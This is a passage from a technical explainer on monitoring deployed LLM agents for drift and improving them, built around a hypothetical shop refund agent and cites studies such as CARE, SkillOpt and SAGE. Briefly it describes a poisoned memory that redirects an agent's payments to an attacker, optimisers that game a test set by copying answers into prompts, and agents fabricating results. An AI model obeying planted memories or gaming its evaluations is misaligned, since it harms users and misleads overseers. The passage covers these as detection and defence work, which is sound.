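The calculation also assumes that the shop knows its normal failure rate. If the rate were really 5.5%, the chart with a threshold of 8 would raise a false alarm about every 50,000 tasks, or every five days instead of every three months. An error of half a percentage point is quite likely when the rate is estimated from a few hundred reviewed cases. The chart is tuned to a particular size of change, and would need about 8,000 tasks to detect a rise to 6%.

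Separate charts for different kinds of request can reveal concentrated failures sooner. A chart of only the 150 daily requests that the new return period affected would pass 8 after 24 failures in a row, in about four hours. The chart for all tasks would need about 3,500 tasks to pass 8, or a little over eight hours, and wouldn't show where the problem was.

### Late outcomes

These times assume that the shop learns every outcome immediately. If it waits seven days for complaints before recording a task as a success or a failure, every outcome enters the chart a week late. With a threshold of 8, the alarm comes seven days and four and a half hours after the change. By then the agent has handled about 72,000 tasks and produced about 1,440 extra failures, compared with 37 if the shop learned outcomes immediately.

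The shop can get an earlier but weaker signal. Suppose a third of failures lead to a complaint within a day. Early complaints would then rise from 1.67% to 2.33% of tasks, and a chart of them would need about 5,800 tasks to detect the rise, so the alarm would come about 38 hours after the change. This works only if customers complain as promptly as before. Alternatively, the shop can chart the judge model's immediate verdicts. With the error rates given earlier, the judge would flag 8.4% of tasks instead of 6.9%, and the alarm would come after about 4,000 tasks, or ten hours, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

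### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that such tests lose their guarantees when people keep checking the data and may stop at any time, because every check is another chance for a false alarm.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms. The data were a judge model's scores for a fixed set of answers that people had also scored. Li reran a test at the 5% level after each new score, using a rolling window, and calls this the industry default. When nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm on 75% of streams of assistant answers and 67% of streams of summaries.

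An e-process stays valid however often someone checks it. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money and can't expect to gain if the hypothesis is true. In that case, a result Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance of ever reaching 1/α units to α. With α = 0.1, the alarm sounds at 10 units, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% however long the monitor runs. A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, although the average wait for one is long.

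The stronger guarantee can slow detection. Suppose the shop multiplied its stake by 1.4 after each failure and by 0.979 after each success, which is the CUSUM calculation without the reset at zero. After 10,000 normal tasks, the stake would be so small that the agent would have to fail at 7% for about 9,000 more tasks before the stake returned to its starting value. Li limits such losses by using earlier observations to set the size of each bet.

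In the experiments, the e-process raised a false alarm on 3% of unchanged streams of assistant answers. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the e-process detected the switch in 97% of streams. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, detected it in 8%, although Li had calibrated it on 60 unchanged streams. Each stream contained only about 240 re-scored answers, so the result may not hold for months of refund outcomes.

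### When the judge changes

The shop's judge is usually a supplier's model too. If an update lowered its specificity from 97% to 95%, the judge would flag 8.75% of tasks even though the agent still failed on 5%. Without the update, a real rise in the failure rate to 7% would bring the flagged share to only 8.4%, so a chart of the judge's verdicts would react more strongly to the update than to the real rise.

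Li uses an anchor set to tell whether the judge or the agent has changed. The set is a fixed collection of answers that people score before monitoring begins, and the current judge re-scores one of them at regular intervals. The agent can't affect these old answers, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed. One e-process monitors the anchors and another monitors the agent's new work. The method attributes the drift to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or if it comes within a set number of tasks after the alarm on new work.

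If the anchor alarm is too slow, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent. Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, used 200 anchors with one re-scoring every five tasks, and allowed the anchor alarm to come up to 300 tasks late. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers. In a test with an artificial shift in the judge's scores, 50 anchors, one re-scoring every 20 tasks and a shorter allowance, it wrongly attributed the change to the agent in 48 of 60 streams, which would have led a shop that trusted the results to roll back a healthy agent. When the agent and the judge change together, the method is designed to attribute the change to the judge, so the shop should check the agent again after correcting the judge.

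### Changes in a supplier's model

Suppliers change their models and serving software to fix faults, cut costs or cope with heavy demand, and sometimes by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

An outsider can detect many such changes by repeatedly sending the same tiny request. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of the top candidates for that token. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares their averages over the last 24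 responses with those over the previous 24. It flags a change only if the difference is large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average for that endpoint (a model as served by a particular provider).

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is only partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. The seven providers that serve such models had about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together. The lower rate is based on only three changes, none at OpenAI.

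Nobody confirmed these changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. In laboratory tests on altered copies of small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Its main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

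The 2026 method needs only the output text. At the lowest temperature setting, where a model's choice of words is least random, most prompts always produce the same first token. For a few, two tokens are almost tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. The method sends random prompts three times each, keeps those that produce different answers, and later checks whether the mix of answers has changed. Chauvin and colleagues report accuracy comparable to log-probability tracking, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only output text. They tried it on 131 endpoints.

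These methods detect change, so they can't show whether an endpoint was serving the right model at the start. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) checks this by comparing an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted local copy, which is possible only for open-weight models. None of these tests measures the effect on refund decisions, which may be just as good after a model change, or better.

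### Drift in memory and persona

There is little evidence on how quickly deployed agents drift through their own activity. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but the figure comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions.

Saved copies of an agent's memory show which notes are new, but not which note altered a decision. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by returning the agent to the moment before an action, rewriting one retrieved memory to remove any suspect instruction, and letting the agent continue. If the agent then acts differently, that memory influenced the action. In the paper's example, an airline-booking agent retrieves an odd-looking memory that is harmless and a routine-looking one that directs payments to an attacker. Replaying a task for every memory is too slow for live use, so the researchers train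 a model to predict the results.

*DriftGuard* deals with planted or misleading memories, but a refund agent's more common problem may be notes that were once true and are now out of date. The shop could still use the same kind of replay offline, rerunning last week's lost-parcel claims with and without the old note about the courier to see whether the decisions differ.

Persona drift is a change in how an agent behaves over a long session, such as forgetting an instruction to check its work. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) detects signs of it in coding sessions by comparing each user prompt with example sentences about good and bad working habits. The detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one, was 0.92 on prompts Wang had used to improve it and 0.83 on real-session prompts labelled by a language model. Guessing would score 0.5. Because the detector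 examines only what the user writes, it can miss an agent that goes wrong after an ordinary prompt. Showing the alerts to agents made them less likely to fabricate things, but had no significant overall effect on the other three behaviours Wang tested.

### What an alarm should start

When an alarm shows that a number has moved, the next step is to find the cause, because retraining immediately could do harm. If the judge has changed, the agent will learn to score well with the new judge. If the parcel-tracking service was down for a day, the agent will learn to work around a fault that no longer exists.

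The easiest check is to re-score the anchors and look for gaps in the logs, in case the measurement itself is at fault. The shop can then list what changed around the time the trouble began, which the CUSUM chart estimates as the last point at which S was zero. A policy edit made that day would be an obvious possible cause.

The shop can test possible causes by replaying a few hundred recent tasks, both failures and successes, on a copy of the agent that can't make real payments. It restores one part of the configuration at a time to its earlier state and runs each task several times. If the failures disappear when May's memory replaces June's, the new notes probably caused them. If they continue with all the old parts in place, the cause may be new requests, a new rule, or a change in the supplier's model, which the shop can't reverse itself.

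Staff can use targeted tests to examine the affected group more closely. If the alarm came from late returns, they could write 50 cases with purchases between 30 and 60 days old and give the correct decision for each. The agent would refuse nearly all of them, and its stated reasons would point to the old return period. Finding the cause can be harder, even for a model's developer. Anthropic took weeks to trace its 2026 Claude Code regressions.

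### Scheduled and triggered tests

Some tests don't need a detector to trigger them. The shop knew its return period would change on 1 November, so it could have tested the agent on late returns that morning. The same applies to a new tool or an announced model version.

The shop can test for unannounced changes on a schedule, after an alarm, or both. A scheduled test doesn't have to wait for outcomes, because staff have already written the correct answers. It can also reveal problems that no chart measures. However, with weekly tests, a change lasts three and a half days on average before the next test, which means about 700 extra failures if the failure rate has risen to 7%. The answers can also go out of date. For example, a test set written in October would still count the refusal of a 45-day-old purchase as correct.

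Frequent scheduled tests can also cost too much to sustain. Chauvin and colleagues cite DailyBench, a project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They suggest running a cheap check often and investigating more thoroughly when it raises an alert.

A triggered policy can also increase testing gradually. In one of Li's designs, a cheap judge scores every task and an expensive judge scores a small sample, which grows as evidence of a problem builds up. This design cost 21–28% as much as using the expensive judge on everything, compared with 43% for a constant 30% sample. However, it was slower to detect changes, and for the faintest ones it did no better than a constant sample with the same budget.

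For the refund agent, a sensible combination would be an hourly check of the supplier's model, a continuous chart of the judge's verdicts, a weekly test on labelled cases, and an extra test after every known change. The right intervals depend on how much harm an undetected failure would do and how much staff time the shop can spare to handle alarms.

Operators have little official guidance on such choices. Rao, Keller and colleagues collected the views of more than 250 workshop participants and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. Participants asked how to set baselines and how far performance should deviate from them before someone acts. They also lacked reliable correct answers to measure performance against. They asked how often to monitor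 and re-evaluate, and whether to do so on a schedule or in response to events. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The report doesn't measure how many operators have these problems, and it doesn't answer the questions about timing.

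## From a diagnosed failure to a candidate change

Replaying tasks with an earlier memory or prompt can show that a recent change did harm, but it doesn't help with faults that were there from the start or show what to write instead. For that, the shop has to find the decision that went wrong in individual failures and work out why the agent made it.

### Finding the first wrong decision

A mistake often becomes visible at a later step than the one where it happened. If the refund agent misreads a purchase date, correctly counts the days from the wrong date and then refuses the refund, the refusal is a consequence of the misreading. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive error, defined as the earliest wrong step whose correction would make the task succeed. In one of its examples, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12 and reports five shared films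 instead of six at step 19. The decisive error is at step 16, where the agent overlooks *Demon Slayer* when it compares two lists.

Language models are not yet reliable at finding this step. When Deng and colleagues showed models the whole record of a failure and asked for the decisive step, the models were right in 15–18% of 184 cases from the Who&When benchmark. Their own method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards through the map. It found the exact step in 49–53% of cases, depending on the model. On 300 runs from a second benchmark, with deliberately inserted errors, it found the step in 76–80% but named the right type of error in only 34–41%. Even so, when the researchers gave these diagnoses to a program that writes skills, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the program's usual method.

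A failure is easier to diagnose when it can be compared with a successful run of the same task. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu et al., 2026) describes a system at Huawei that gives the agent the correct answer and has it work out the steps that lead there. A second model rejects runs that merely repeat the answer. The system then looks for the first action where the failed run diverges from the successful one. On questions about telephone networks, the full system raised accuracy from 43.4% to 86.9%. Without successful runs for comparison, accuracy reached only 57.8%.

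A task may have several valid routes, so a departure from one successful run isn't always an error. Feng, Wang and Sun (2026), in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, instead look for the point where a failed run stops making progress. They score each step on whether the tool call worked, whether the result was closer to the correct answer than any before it, and whether the agent tried something new. A stronger model then continues from that point. If the model succeeds, the difference between its ending and the failed one suggests a small addition to the skill, and the useful first half of the run stays unchanged. Both methods need the correct answer, which the shop has only for cases that staff have reviewed.

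The shop can test a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and rerunning the task from there. One success proves little, since an agent that fails half the time will often succeed on a second attempt anyway. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore compares each correction with a placebo change at the same step. It also notes that a correction can work even if it comes after the earliest cause. For example, a check just before payment could stop a wrong refund even though the agent misread the date much earlier.

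Some failures are accidents that call for no change. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses each failure separately and then groups those with the same apparent cause, so that edits address recurring faults. The accuracy of a system at Huawei fell from 86.9% to 68.6% when it worked from individual diagnoses instead of grouped ones.

### Deciding what was at fault

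The decisive step shows where a task went wrong but not which part of the system to repair. For example, an agent that refuses a 45-day-old return because its prompt still has a 30-day limit is following its instructions, so the prompt needs the repair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming the agent. The table below adapts the categories from *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) to the refund agent.

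| Part at fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | It marks a correct refusal as a failure | Recalibrate the judge and discard the label |
| Infrastructure | The payment system times out | Restore the service and draw no conclusion about the agent |
| Tool or surrounding software | The order lookup returns the wrong customer's order | Fix the code |
| Prompt or skill | The text gives the old return period | Correct the text |
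| Model | The agent has the right rule and data but still decides wrongly | Clarify the text or update the weights |

Several parts of a system can contribute to one failure. For example, an outdated search result may lead to a plausible but wrong plan, which the agent then carries out faithfully. Replays can separate the causes if the trace contains the exact prompt, tool results and software version. If replays don't identify the cause, labeling it unknown is safer than training on a guess.

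### When retraining hides a broken tool

Suppose the order lookup normally writes 3 November as "03/11", and a supplier's update changes this to "11/03". The agent now reads the purchase date as 11 March and refuses the refund. If the shop attributes these failures to the model and trains it on the corrected decisions, the model may learn to read the month first. It would then misread dates from other tools, which still put the day first. When the supplier restores the old format, the agent would refuse the same refunds again, this time because of the retraining.

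Tool faults can also leave an agent with too little to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with tools that failed at random, then tested it with working tools. The model's success rate changed little when up to about 5% of calls failed during training. At higher failure rates, it completed too few tasks to get a reliable training signal.

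However, training with faulty tools can be useful when it is deliberate. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with failed calls, partial results and unclear instructions that gradually become harder to handle. The resulting model did about as well or better on standard benchmarks and much better under noisy conditions. Its developers knew which faults they had added and varied them, so the model could learn general habits such as retrying a failed call. A shop that mistakes a single tool fault for a model error, and trains on it, teaches the model to depend on that fault.

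### Choosing what to change

The same wrong refusal could lead to a memory note, a new line in a skill, an extra check in the workflow or a round of training.

| Change | Time to make | Tasks affected | Inspection | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory note | Seconds | Those that retrieve the note | Easy for one note, hard for thousands | Delete the note and any later notes based on it |
| Prompt or skill | Hours or days | All tasks for a prompt, or those that load the skill | Compare two texts | Restore the old text |
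| Tool or workflow | Hours to weeks | All that pass through that step | Code review and software tests | Restore the old code, if stored data still fits it |
| Weights | Hours to weeks | Potentially all | Mainly by testing behaviour | Reload the old checkpoint, losing every lesson learned since |

Improving an agent by changing text, such as its prompt, usually takes fewer trial runs than changing its model's weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt optimiser with reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights according to a score for each run. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, the prompt optimiser scored 6% higher on average across six tasks and needed up to 35 times fewer runs. The optimiser could write a rule based on a run's reasoning, tool results and any error messages, whereas a score shows only how well the run went.

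An optimised prompt is easy to inspect only if it stays reasonably short. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes a method that shortens prompts after optimisation and shows how much of the score remains at each length.

Text can also be reused with another model or agent, though some of the benefit may be lost. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) developed a spreadsheet skill in OpenAI's Codex and moved it to Claude Code, with GPT-5.5 as the model in both. Accuracy in Claude Code rose from 22.1% to 81.8%. But a skill developed for GPT-5.4 raised the score of the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano by only 3 points, while one developed on the small model itself raised it by 19. The shop should therefore retest its old skills if it changes supplier.

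For the refund agent, a sensible order is to repair broken tools first, then correct wrong or missing instructions, and retrain only if the model keeps making the same mistake when it has the right information. A firm limit, such as no refund above £200 without staff approval, should be enforced in the workflow, so that it applies even if the model doesn't follow its prompt. Cost can also justify retraining, as with NVIDIA's small routing model.

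### How a text optimiser works

SkillOpt applies some of the discipline of model training to a skill document while the agent's weights stay fixed. One model performs the tasks and a second, the optimiser, edits the skill. A standard round has five steps:

1. The agent attempts 40 tasks with the current skill, and the system records each run and its score.
2. The optimiser reads the failures and successes separately, in groups of eight. It proposes new rules from the failures and identifies what to preserve from the successes. Reading several runs together makes it less likely to write a rule for a single odd case.
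3. It merges duplicate proposals and ranks the rest. The system applies at most four edits, each of which adds, deletes or replaces a piece of text. This limit later falls to two.
4. The agent tries the edited skill on a separate selection set. The system keeps the new skill only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie leaves the old skill in place.
5. If the new skill fails, the system records the rejected edits and the drop in score. The optimiser sees this record during the rest of that pass through the training tasks, so it can avoid proposing the same thing again.

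For the refund agent, the optimiser might propose "approve any return within 60 days". On the selection set, this would fix the late returns but wrongly refund clearance goods, so the score might fall. With that failure recorded, the optimiser could next propose "approve returns within 60 days, except clearance goods".

After each full pass, the system also runs the same sample of tasks with both the previous pass's skill and the current one. The optimiser uses the differences to write longer-term guidance in a protected part of the document.

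With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised accuracy on SpreadsheetBench from 41.8% with no skill to 80.7%, about 8 points higher than the 72.9% reached with an expert-written skill. The finished skills were 300 to 2,000 tokens long and took only one to four accepted edits, few enough for someone at the shop to read them all.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the spreadsheet tasks, the standard version scored 77.5%. It scored 75.7% without the edit limit and 72.9% without the record of rejected edits. Removing both the comparison between passes and the optimiser's notes on past edits lowered the score to 55.0%, but lowered scores on each of the other two benchmarks by less than 2 points. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the paper lists two mathematics scores, 61.3% and 56.5%, for the same default limit of four edits.

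The selection step also has a weakness, because an edit can raise the average score while causing regressions (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *SAGE*).

### Turning failures into tests

A failure the shop has diagnosed can also become a permanent test, but running the case again may not reproduce it, because the model may answer differently and the order may have changed since. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a method that replays most of an incident from the record and runs new code only at chosen points. If the agent paid a refund twice because its retry code didn't check for an earlier payment, the test would replay the customer's message, the model's decision and the order lookup, and run only the new payment code. In a trial on six recorded failures, such tests detected every unrepaired fault and accepted the repairs. Testing a new prompt is harder because the model has to run again, and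 one run may not be typical.

The expected answer needs as much care as the replay. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), researchers put faults into past software changes and had language models write tests that nobody checked. For 8.4–16.9% of the faults, the tests were written to pass on the faulty behaviour, so they would have failed after a later repair. Between 83% and 91% of those faults then survived to the end of the project history studied. A team that builds tests from its agent's current behaviour runs the same risk.

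A test set made only of failures would miss new errors that a change introduces. *Pioneer Agent* pairs each set of confirmed failures with a regression set of cases that the model handled correctly. The regression set covers the different types of request and is 30–100% the size of the failure set.

### Separate cases for learning, selection and audit

The shop should divide its cases into three groups before any editing starts. The optimiser reads the learning cases, including their correct answers. The shop uses the selection cases, which the optimiser doesn't read, to decide which candidate to keep. It sets the audit cases aside until it has made that choice, then uses them to measure how good the choice is.

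If an optimiser used the same cases for learning and selection, it could succeed by copying answers into the prompt. For example, it might add an instruction to refund a customer with a broken blue kettle, which would help only with that test case. *HarnessEvolve* has a separate model check each edit for copied questions and answers, and rejects edits that add more than five examples. Without these checks, accuracy on unseen tasks fell from 86.9% to 80.1%.

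A candidate chosen on selection cases needs a separate audit on different cases, because the top scorer among many candidates is partly lucky. GEPA, for example, returns the prompt with the best average on its selection set, so that average is likely to overstate how well the prompt will do elsewhere. If the shop goes back to editing because of the audit result, the audit cases have become selection cases and the next audit needs new ones.

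Cases about the same incident should go into the same group. If a courier loses a van full of parcels and 40 customers write in, a random split would put nearly identical messages in all three groups, so a rule that fits only that incident would look general.

### CARE: a loop for food-delivery support

CARE is a loop that updates a live support agent's weights in response to its failures. Keeta, part of the Chinese company Meituan, uses it for customer service in Brazil, Hong Kong and five Gulf states. The agent handles complaints about missing items, late deliveries, refunds and similar problems, and originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a cheaper model of its own.

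The engineers began with Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, and trained it on filtered conversations from the existing system. The resulting model, V0, passed 93.0% of simulated cases, compared with 79.0% for the original Gemma. But inspection confirmed problems in 6.42% of V0's simulated conversations, compared with 5.59% for the original Gemma and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. V0 had learned the company's procedures from old conversations, but it made errors that appeared only when it acted on its own.

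V0 and its successors handled part of the live traffic, and an external commercial frontier model inspected their conversations around the clock. The inspector received the messages, tool results and applicable policy, but not the version that produced the conversation or anyone else's ratings of it. It gave each conversation a suspicion score and prioritized the most suspicious ones for full analysis, but also selected some borderline and low-scoring ones to find new kinds of failure. A separate reviewer then challenged each analysis, and only failures with complete evidence counted as confirmed "bad cases".

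Confirmed failures are then sorted by cause, using the table above, and only those caused by the model become training data. Sorting can be difficult because a failure can have more than one cause. In one case, a customer had paid for desserts from one merchant, but the order never went through. The agent reported on a three-day-old order from a different merchant. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but showed a confirmation card for the same old order. The customer confirmed the card and ended up with a human agent, without anyone having checked the right order. The agent's first error was to report on the old order after the customer had named the other merchant. But the lookup tool had also returned that old order three times, and retraining the model wouldn't repair the tool.

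For a model failure, the system cuts the conversation just before the first wrong decision. An external model, GPT-5.6-Sol, writes the smallest correction to that one reply, and an independent verifier checks it. The correction can use only what the agent could have known at that point. If the tool had returned "not picked up" and the agent claimed that the food was still being prepared, the correction may remove the claim but may not add a status that became available later. The correction must also follow the policy in force at the time. The training data therefore contain several versions of the policy, and each example includes the relevant one so that the model learns to follow the policy it is given.

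**Self-distillation.** In training, the model produces a new reply at the point where it went wrong. A frozen copy of the same model acts as teacher and also sees the diagnosis and the correction. For each token of the new reply, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to possible next tokens:

loss = max(0, Σ q(v) × [ln q(v) − ln p(v)])

p(v) is the learning model's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. Suppose the learning model gives 80% to a word that starts a report on the old order and 20% to one that starts a question about which order the customer means. The teacher, which is given the correction, assigns them 20% and 80%. The loss is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.83, and training moves the learning model towards the question. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the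 two copies nearly agree and the loss is close to zero, so most of the model's behaviour stays unchanged.

Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which are more common training methods, both failed on the same few hundred corrections. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the corrected replies, and the resulting model made tool calls without stopping. Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer each corrected reply to the original, and the resulting model handed customers to a human in the first turn. That model passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, yet its bad-case rate was 1.88%, because a conversation that ends immediately contains few decisions to get wrong. Jiang and colleagues think there were too few examples to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning had worked for V0 with about fifty times as much data.

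**Testing and promotion.** A candidate first faces 559 simulated cases, which the system generates from the latest policy and then freezes. A simulated customer talks to the agent, and a simulated business system carries out its actions. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, do nothing forbidden and bring about the right final state. Saying that a refund has gone through doesn't count unless the simulated system paid it. The inspection procedure then looks for bad cases in the same conversations. The two results form one score:

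S = ½ × [simulation accuracy + (100 − bad-case rate)]

Under the parity rule, a candidate must score at least as high as the current version. A candidate that passes then serves part of the live traffic alongside GPT-5.4, and a person decides whether to promote it.

| Version | Simulation accuracy (%) | Bad-case rate (%) | Combined score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
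| GPT-5.4 | 96.80 | 4.60 | 96.10 | – |
| V0 | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The five rounds took place between July and October 2026. Bad cases fell from about 36 in 559 conversations to 11, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in simulation accuracy from 93.0% to 94.1% is about six more cases and could be chance. The same inspection procedure identified the failures for training and counted the bad cases in the test, so some of the fall in bad cases may reflect the inspector's standards. Simulation accuracy, which depends partly on what the simulated system did, improved much less.

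The parity rule permitted V5 even though it passed about six fewer simulated cases than V4. Its lower bad-case rate more than made up for this in the combined score. The engineers had tried four variants of the training method on these 559 cases and deployed the one with the highest score. That selection probably makes V5's score of 96.07 a little optimistic.

Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings with four or five stars. V5's lead over GPT-5.4 has a p-value of 0.47, which corresponds to a 95% interval from roughly 3 points worse to 6 points better. Jiang and colleagues reasonably describe this as parity. The offline score didn't reliably predict satisfaction from one version to the next. V1 scored higher than V0 offline but trailed GPT-5.4 by more in satisfaction, though few customers left ratings in the early periods. The clearest commercial gain was in cost. Full replacement would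 reduce the cost per service order by 70.5%, not counting research and extra staff.

CARE still relies on an external frontier model for inspection, attribution and repair. Jiang and colleagues describe it as self-improving in its weights and training experience but not autonomous. They keep these jobs outside the model being trained because a model that diagnosed its own failures could reinforce its errors. Engineers also repair the tools and instructions, and staff may review cases that the inspector can't settle.

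The authors acknowledge several gaps in the evidence. They haven't measured how closely the simulator matches real customers, or calibrated the bad-case rate against human reviewers in the languages the agent uses. Changes to the surrounding software overlapped with the model updates, so the trend across versions isn't due to the model alone. They test each candidate only on the latest policy, so they don't know whether it would still follow an earlier one correctly. They also don't report how often attribution was right, so a tool or an instruction may have caused some of the failures used for training.

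## The release gate: comparing a candidate with the current version case by case

Many learning loops keep a candidate if it raises the average score on a test set, as SkillOpt does with its selection cases. The average doesn't show which cases changed. Suppose the shop has a test set of 200 difficult refund cases. The current version solves 150 of them, and two candidates each solve 154:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
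|---|---|---|
| Wins (cases that only the candidate solves) | 4 | 24 |
| Regressions (cases that only the current version solves) | 0 | 20 |
| Total solved | 154 | 154 |
| Share of previously solved cases broken | 0% | 13% |

Both candidates raise the score from 75% to 77%, so a gate based on the average would treat them alike. But candidate B fails more than one in eight of the cases the current version solves. Staff may have stopped checking cases like these because the agent has been handling them correctly.

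### Running both versions on the same cases

To count wins and regressions, the shop has to run both versions on the same cases, which is called a paired comparison. Only the cases that one version solves and the other gets wrong help show which version is better.

Pairing also removes the noise from some cases being harder than others. If the shop tested each version on its own random set of 200 cases, one set might be easier, and the 2-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. When both versions run on the same cases, the standard error is about 1 point for candidate A and 3.3 points for candidate B. It is larger for B because B's results differ from the current version's on 44 cases, compared with four for A.

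Some differences come from randomness in the agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of programming tasks. Each configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the lowest temperature setting. An agent compared with an exact copy of itself will therefore show some wins and regressions. If the refund agent solves 40 of the 200 cases only half the time, two runs of the same version will differ on about 20 of them.

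*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends several runs per task, especially to measure small improvements. If the shop ran each case five times with each version, it could distinguish a case that the candidate now always gets wrong from one that both versions sometimes get wrong.

### SAGE's three conditions

SAGE is a gate that Wang and colleagues designed to replace SkillOpt's rule. It counts the wins, w, and the regressions, ℓ, and accepts a candidate only if all three of these conditions hold:

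1. **The weighted net gain is positive:** w − λℓ > 0. The weight λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to offset one regression.
2. **The result is unlikely to be luck:** p < α, where p = P[Binomial(w + ℓ, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ w] and α is the chosen significance level, such as 5%.
3. **Regressions stay under a cap:** ℓ/n ≤ τ, where n is the number of cases that the current version solves and τ is the largest share that a candidate may break.

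The second condition is a one-sided exact test on the cases where the versions differ. With λ = 1, p is the chance of getting at least w heads when tossing a fair coin once for each of those cases. For 5 wins and 3 regressions, 93 of the 256 possible sequences of 8 tosses contain at least 5 heads, so p is about 0.36 and the candidate fails. For 8 wins and no regressions, p is 1/256, or about 0.004, and the candidate passes at the 5% level. With λ = 2, the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, so the candidate needs more wins to pass.

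Wang and colleagues print the formula with ">" where it needs "≥". They state that p = 1 when the two versions never differ, which is true only with "≥". If someone copied the misprinted formula into a release gate, a candidate with one win and no regressions would get p = 0 and pass.

At the 5% level with λ = 1, a candidate with no regressions needs 5 wins, one with 1 regression needs 7, and one with 20 regressions needs 33. Candidate B has 20 regressions and 24 wins, so it fails clearly, with a p-value of 0.33. Candidate A fails narrowly, with a p-value of 0.06, although it had no regressions.

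Wang and colleagues tested the gate by keeping SkillOpt's optimiser and changing only the acceptance rule. They used five benchmarks and four models, for 20 settings in all. The regression rate, the share of solved cases that an accepted edit broke, fell in 19 settings and stayed the same in the other. The final score was higher in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the score rose from 34.15 to 48.78 and the regression rate fell from 36.5% to zero.

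A version with the paired comparison but no significance test gained 6.2 of the 8.7 points, so most of the benefit came from counting regressions case by case. SAGE probably gains because later edits build on a less damaged skill. It can't gain by finding better edits, because from the same starting skill it accepts only edits that SkillOpt's rule would also accept.

Wang and colleagues don't report the values of λ, α and τ they used or the sizes of the validation sets, so it is unclear how much evidence an edit needed. They also give no margins of error. Their baseline may have been weak, too. In their test, SkillOpt scored 47.6% on SpreadsheetBench and SAGE scored 51.2%, but SkillOpt scored 74.6% when Jiang and colleagues ran it with the same DeepSeek model to compare it with HarnessEvolve. The agent software was probably different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gate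 may add less to an agent that already works well.

The method also requires a clear right or wrong verdict on each case, and it gives all regressions the same weight. For the refund agent, wrongly paying £500 would count the same as wrongly refusing £5. The error guarantee covers one comparison, not a long series of decisions based on the same cases.

### Rules that limit regressions directly

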